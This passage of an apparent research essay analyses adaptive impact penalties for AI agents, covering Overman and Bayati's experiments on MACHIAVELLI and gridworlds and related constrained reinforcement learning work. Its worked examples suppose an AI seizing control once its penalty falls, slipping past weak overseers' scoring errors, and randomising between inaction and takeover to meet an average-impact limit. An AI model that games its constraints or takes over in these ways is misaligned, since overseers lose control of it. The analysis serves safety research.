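Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Sonnet's options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that number. The researchers ran each setting ten times for 100 steps per run, with λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1.

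| Game and setting | Violations | Reward | Peak λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, always default | 0% | 35.0 | – |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 0.82 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 0.57 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 0.49 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | – |
| *Pendragon Rising*, always default | 0% | 250.0 | – |
| Target 5% | 6.1% | 316.2 | 0.89 |
| Target 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 0.76 |
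| Target 15% | 12.0% | 343.3 | 0.71 |
| No penalty | 30.0% | 435.0 | – |

The violation rates came close to their targets in both games. The 5% target was slightly too strict for a run of 100 steps, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the extra term not having had time to vanish. With a 15% target, the agent earned as much as the agent with no penalty in the first game, but about a fifth less in the second. The peak values of λ differed between the games even for the same target, so a designer who copied a fixed λ from one to the other would probably have gotten a different rate of harm.

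These games are an easy test in one respect, because separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for every option before the agent acted, since the default depended on those counts. A designer with such a detector could rule out the worst options directly. The results are good evidence that the rule finds a λ to match a target, but weaker evidence that a designer with this much information needs a penalty. The loss is also a count that can exceed 1, while the theorem assumes it can't.

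In a software-engineering test with 300 tasks, the agent produced harmful results in 55.0% of tasks without a penalty. With targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, it did so in 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of tasks, respectively. The penalty also reduced the share of tasks the agent solved from 29.0% to between 13.0% and 17.7%.

The comparison with ordinary AUP used a 10-by-12 gridworld where eight species are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. An agent crosses the grid and harms any animals in the squares it enters. Its default is to stay still. The table compares a fixed λ of 0.2 with an adjusting λ that has a target of 22.5%, over 70 steps from the same starting conditions.

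| Season and agent | Harm | Squares visited | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed λ | 88 | 34 | 24 steps |
| Summer, adjusting λ | 61 | 24 | 14 steps |
| Winter, fixed λ | 19 | 19 | 33 steps |
| Winter, adjusting λ | 55 | 36 | 12 steps |

The agent with an adjusting λ was more careful in summer and explored more in winter. Overman and Bayati consider its extra winter harm the right trade-off, because in winter each square has fewer animals and exploring earns more reward. But its total harm over the two seasons was 116, compared with 107 for the fixed λ. The rule can't correct this, because its loss in this gridworld is 1 whether the agent harms one animal or ten.

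Longer runs of 1,000 steps give a fairer comparison. Both agents caused harm on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, but the one with an adjusting λ earned a modestly higher total reward, 70 compared with 62. Its rate of harm was also much more consistent from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3.

### How higher stakes delay the guarantee

The extra term depends on how far λ may have to rise, which depends on the stakes. Let B be the largest utility advantage that any action has over the default, and let κ be the smallest penalty Δ on any harmful action. No harmful action can beat the default once λ reaches B/κ. The proof still works if B/κ replaces λ̄.

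Suppose κ is 0.1, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.

| B | Sufficient λ | Extra term after 1,000 steps | Steps until the extra term is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 100,100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,100 |

The average loss can never be more than 1, so the bound is useless until it falls below 1. When B is 100, this takes more than 10,000 steps, or over 27 years for an AI that makes one important decision a day.

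A tighter proof wouldn't remove the delay. Overman and Bayati construct a case with a single situation, a harmless default, and one harmful action with a penalty of 1. If the harmful action has a utility of 10 and α is 0.01, an agent that starts with λ at 0 takes the action 102 times in a row before λ is high enough to stop the agent. If the utility is 1,000, the agent takes the action about 10,100 times.

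Weak overseers add to the delay. If their scoring errors add up to at most σ, the smallest penalty on a harmful action could be 2σ too low. Suppose perfect overseers would give every harmful action a penalty of at least 0.1. With a σ of 0.04, the guaranteed penalty falls to 0.02, and the sufficient λ rises from 10 to 50 when B is 1. With a σ of 0.05 or more, this argument gives no sufficient λ. The overseers are most likely to make large errors when the AI proposes something they don't understand, which is also when the ministry relies on them most.

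The designer could make η larger, so that λ rises faster. Lekeufack and colleagues tested a similar rule on a simulated robot that crossed a busy junction, using the recorded movements of real pedestrians. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people. The robot never hit anyone when the rule's steps were large enough, but it hit people when the steps were close to zero, because λ hardly changed before the robot reached the crowd.

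But large steps can skip over the usable range. Multiplying both η and the utilities by 100 leaves the delay unchanged. Suppose the designer does this for a major emergency, which raises η to 10, and then uses the same AI for the original outbreak. With an α of 0.01, each harmless step lowers λ by 0.1. That is more than the width of the usable range for the original outbreak, so the AI could go from inaction to a takeover in one step.

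She could instead start λ at the value that is sure to prevent harm. The extra term then falls to 1/(t + 1), however high the stakes, but the AI begins by doing nothing. With a B of 100, λ would start at 1,000. If α is 0.01 and η is 0.1, λ falls by only 0.001 per step. The AI would need half a million steps before it could choose a useful plan that beats the default only when λ is below 500.

### Catastrophes that happen once

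Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events". They recommend using it alongside monitoring of individual actions. Multiplying the bound by the number of steps shows why. The total loss can be as high as

α × (t + 1) + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

Even with α at 0 and λ starting at λ̄, this allows a total loss of 1, which is one takeover.

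The problem is worse when α is above zero, because the rule keeps lowering λ until harm occurs. In the original outbreak example, the usable range of λ is 0.0056 to 0.1. Suppose the AI faces the same choice at every step, only a takeover counts as harm, and the ministry could somehow reverse one. With α at 0.01, η at 0.1 and a starting λ of 0.2, the AI is idle for 101 steps and contains the outbreak for the next 94. By then, λ has fallen to 0.005, so the AI takes over, which raises λ to 0.104. The AI is then idle for five steps, contains the outbreak for 94 and takes over again. This cycle repeats forever, with one takeover in every 100 steps, the rate the designer specified by setting α to 0.01.

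A floor under λ would prevent this, but to set it above 0.0056, the designer has to know the lower bound, which she hoped to avoid calculating. Setting α to 0 doesn't help, because λ then never falls, so an AI that starts idle stays idle.

The method is better suited to the many small decisions within a large operation. For example, an AI might schedule thousands of vaccine deliveries, where a mistake wastes some doses and staff can correct it the next day. A target of 1% makes sense for errors like these, and the rule would soon have plenty of data.

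Good performance on small decisions doesn't protect against a large one, though. Suppose a harmful shortcut in scheduling adds 0.01 of utility and 10 units of impact, so the AI takes it only when λ is below 0.001. With α at 0.01 and η at 0.001, λ ends up moving between about 0.001 and 0.002, and one delivery in 100 goes wrong. That range is well below 0.0056, so if the ministry then asks the same AI to stop an outbreak, the AI takes over on its first decision. The theorem still holds, because one takeover among thousands of deliveries barely changes the average.

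Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a way to set λ before the AI acts, which doesn't require repeated attempts at the task but does require many past cases. The designer collects n past cases, works out what the AI would have done in each at every λ, and picks the lowest λ at which the average loss is no more than α − (1 − α)/n. The expected loss in the next case is then at most α, provided that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones and that lowering λ never reduces the harm. For an α of 0.001, the threshold is negative unless n is at least 999, and no ministry has records of 999 comparable outbreaks.

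### λ as the price of a harm limit

Researchers adjusted penalties this way long before anyone applied the idea to AUP. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent has a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

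The fine is λ. During training, the agent maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

while the program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. As *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the fall in λ lets the agent concentrate on its reward again once it respects the limit. Overman and Bayati's rule has the same form, but it runs while the AI is in use and responds to each loss separately.

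The main argument for this approach is that people find it easier to choose a limit than a coefficient. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer cannot check before training which λ will give her the safety she wants. They compared several methods on their benchmark and were surprised that agents with a gradually adjusting λ did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates the coefficient from scratch at every update.

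Fixed coefficients can be hard to choose for groups of agents. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) tested 414 pairs of fixed coefficients, and only seven produced behaviour that met the constraints. Its method instead trains one policy to act well at any coefficient values and adjusts those values while the agents are running.

Critics object that someone still has to define the cost, so a constraint may only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that an AI could learn costs from human feedback, as it can learn rewards. They also expect a cost such as hitting a person to apply to many tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. This is a good argument for familiar harms, but it helps less with an overreaching plan that nobody has thought of.

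An adjusting λ can also overshoot. One λ may not suit every situation, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to give each situation its own. This could help an AI whose tasks have very different stakes. But the paper reports that such a network tends to respond late, so the penalty stays too low while the agent breaks the constraint, then rises so far that the agent becomes overcautious. To make training more stable, the paper adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

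If λ overshoots during training, the agent can end up idle, as may have happened in SafeLife. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". When its agents trained on a penalty without any reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. A very high λ has nearly the same effect, because it makes the task reward negligible compared with the penalty.

### Randomising between inaction and a takeover

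A designer could use an impact measure as the cost and set a limit on average impact. This looks like the hard impact limit from earlier, but an AI can keep the average under the limit while still taking a small chance of a very large impact.

In the severe outbreak, where containment has an impact of 70 and the takeover 100, the AI contains the outbreak under a hard limit of 70. If the limit applies only to its average impact, the AI can instead take over with a probability of 70% and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact is then 70 and its average utility is 1.05, compared with 1 for containment. The stretched string passes over containment's pin at a height of 1.05, because mixing two plans can reach any point on the straight line between them.

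The problem also affects the original outbreak, where containment has an impact of only 10. The table shows the AI's best choice under three limits on average impact.

| Limit on average impact | Original outbreak | Severe outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always contain | 10% takeover, 90% nothing |
| 20 | 11% takeover, 89% contain | 20% takeover, 80% nothing |
| 70 | 67% takeover, 33% contain | 70% takeover, 30% nothing |

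In the original outbreak, the AI is sure to contain the disease only if the limit is exactly 10. With a higher limit, it uses the spare impact for a chance of taking over, and with a lower one, it sometimes does nothing. A limit on the average therefore leaves the designer much less room for error than a hard limit or a fixed λ, both of which work over a wide range here.

λ also ends up at the wrong values, the two edges of its usable range. The AI mixes two plans only when their scores are equal, so λ settles at 0.0056 when the limit is between 10 and 100, and at 0.1 when the limit is below 10.

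Such mixtures are a standard feature of constrained problems. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024), which studies when to send data over a network, proves that a random mixture of at most two fixed policies is always enough to achieve the best performance under its constraint. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) describes a "scalarization fallacy", the mistaken belief that a designer who knows the correct λ can fix it and train an ordinary agent. With a fixed λ, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so the agent has no reason to settle on the particular mixture that meets the limit.

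In practice, agents often swing between the two policies during training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked steady, so someone who saw only the average could have thought the figure had learned to crouch. A ministry could make a more serious mistake if half of its simulated AIs did nothing and half took over, but the average impact looked moderate.

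ReLOAD changes the training method so that the final policy converges instead of swinging back and forth. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem by letting λ keep changing while the agent acts. Both methods are useful when the mixture is acceptable, as it may be for a robot that can use a little more energy on some days than on others. In the severe outbreak, they would make the AI better at reaching a policy that includes takeovers.

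### Penalties calculated from a target

The designer can avoid the mixture by applying the limit to each run separately, so that a low-cost run can't make up for a high-cost one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* does this by having the agent track its total cost so far and penalizing the agent only when that total exceeds the limit.

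The paper also gives a λ that is sure to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below a chosen rate α:

λ ≥ (best reward without the limit − best reward within the limit) / (α × limit)

Suppose the ministry sets an impact limit of 80 for the severe outbreak. The best utility is 1.5 without the limit and 1 within it. A λ of 0.625 is enough for a rate of 1%, and 6,250 for one in a million. Both values are far higher than necessary, since any λ above 0.005 makes the takeover score worse than containment. But a high λ does no harm here, because containment stays within the limit.

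A very high λ can still be impractical in training, so the paper's algorithm starts with a high λ and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever all the recent runs have stayed within the limit. Unlike Overman and Bayati's rule, it also sets a minimum for λ. If that minimum is above 0.005, the takeover will score worse than containment even when λ reaches it.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) calculates a penalty from a target in a different setting, a network of agents that may drift into harmful collective behaviour. Its formula makes the penalty inversely proportional to the tolerated rate of compromise, so halving that rate doubles the penalty. The bound behind the formula allows a somewhat smaller penalty than the paper gives, so the error is on the cautious side.

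A designer can't copy this relationship for an ordinary impact penalty. A lower target requires a higher λ, but in the original outbreak the AI does nothing at any λ above 0.1, whatever rate of harm the ministry will tolerate.
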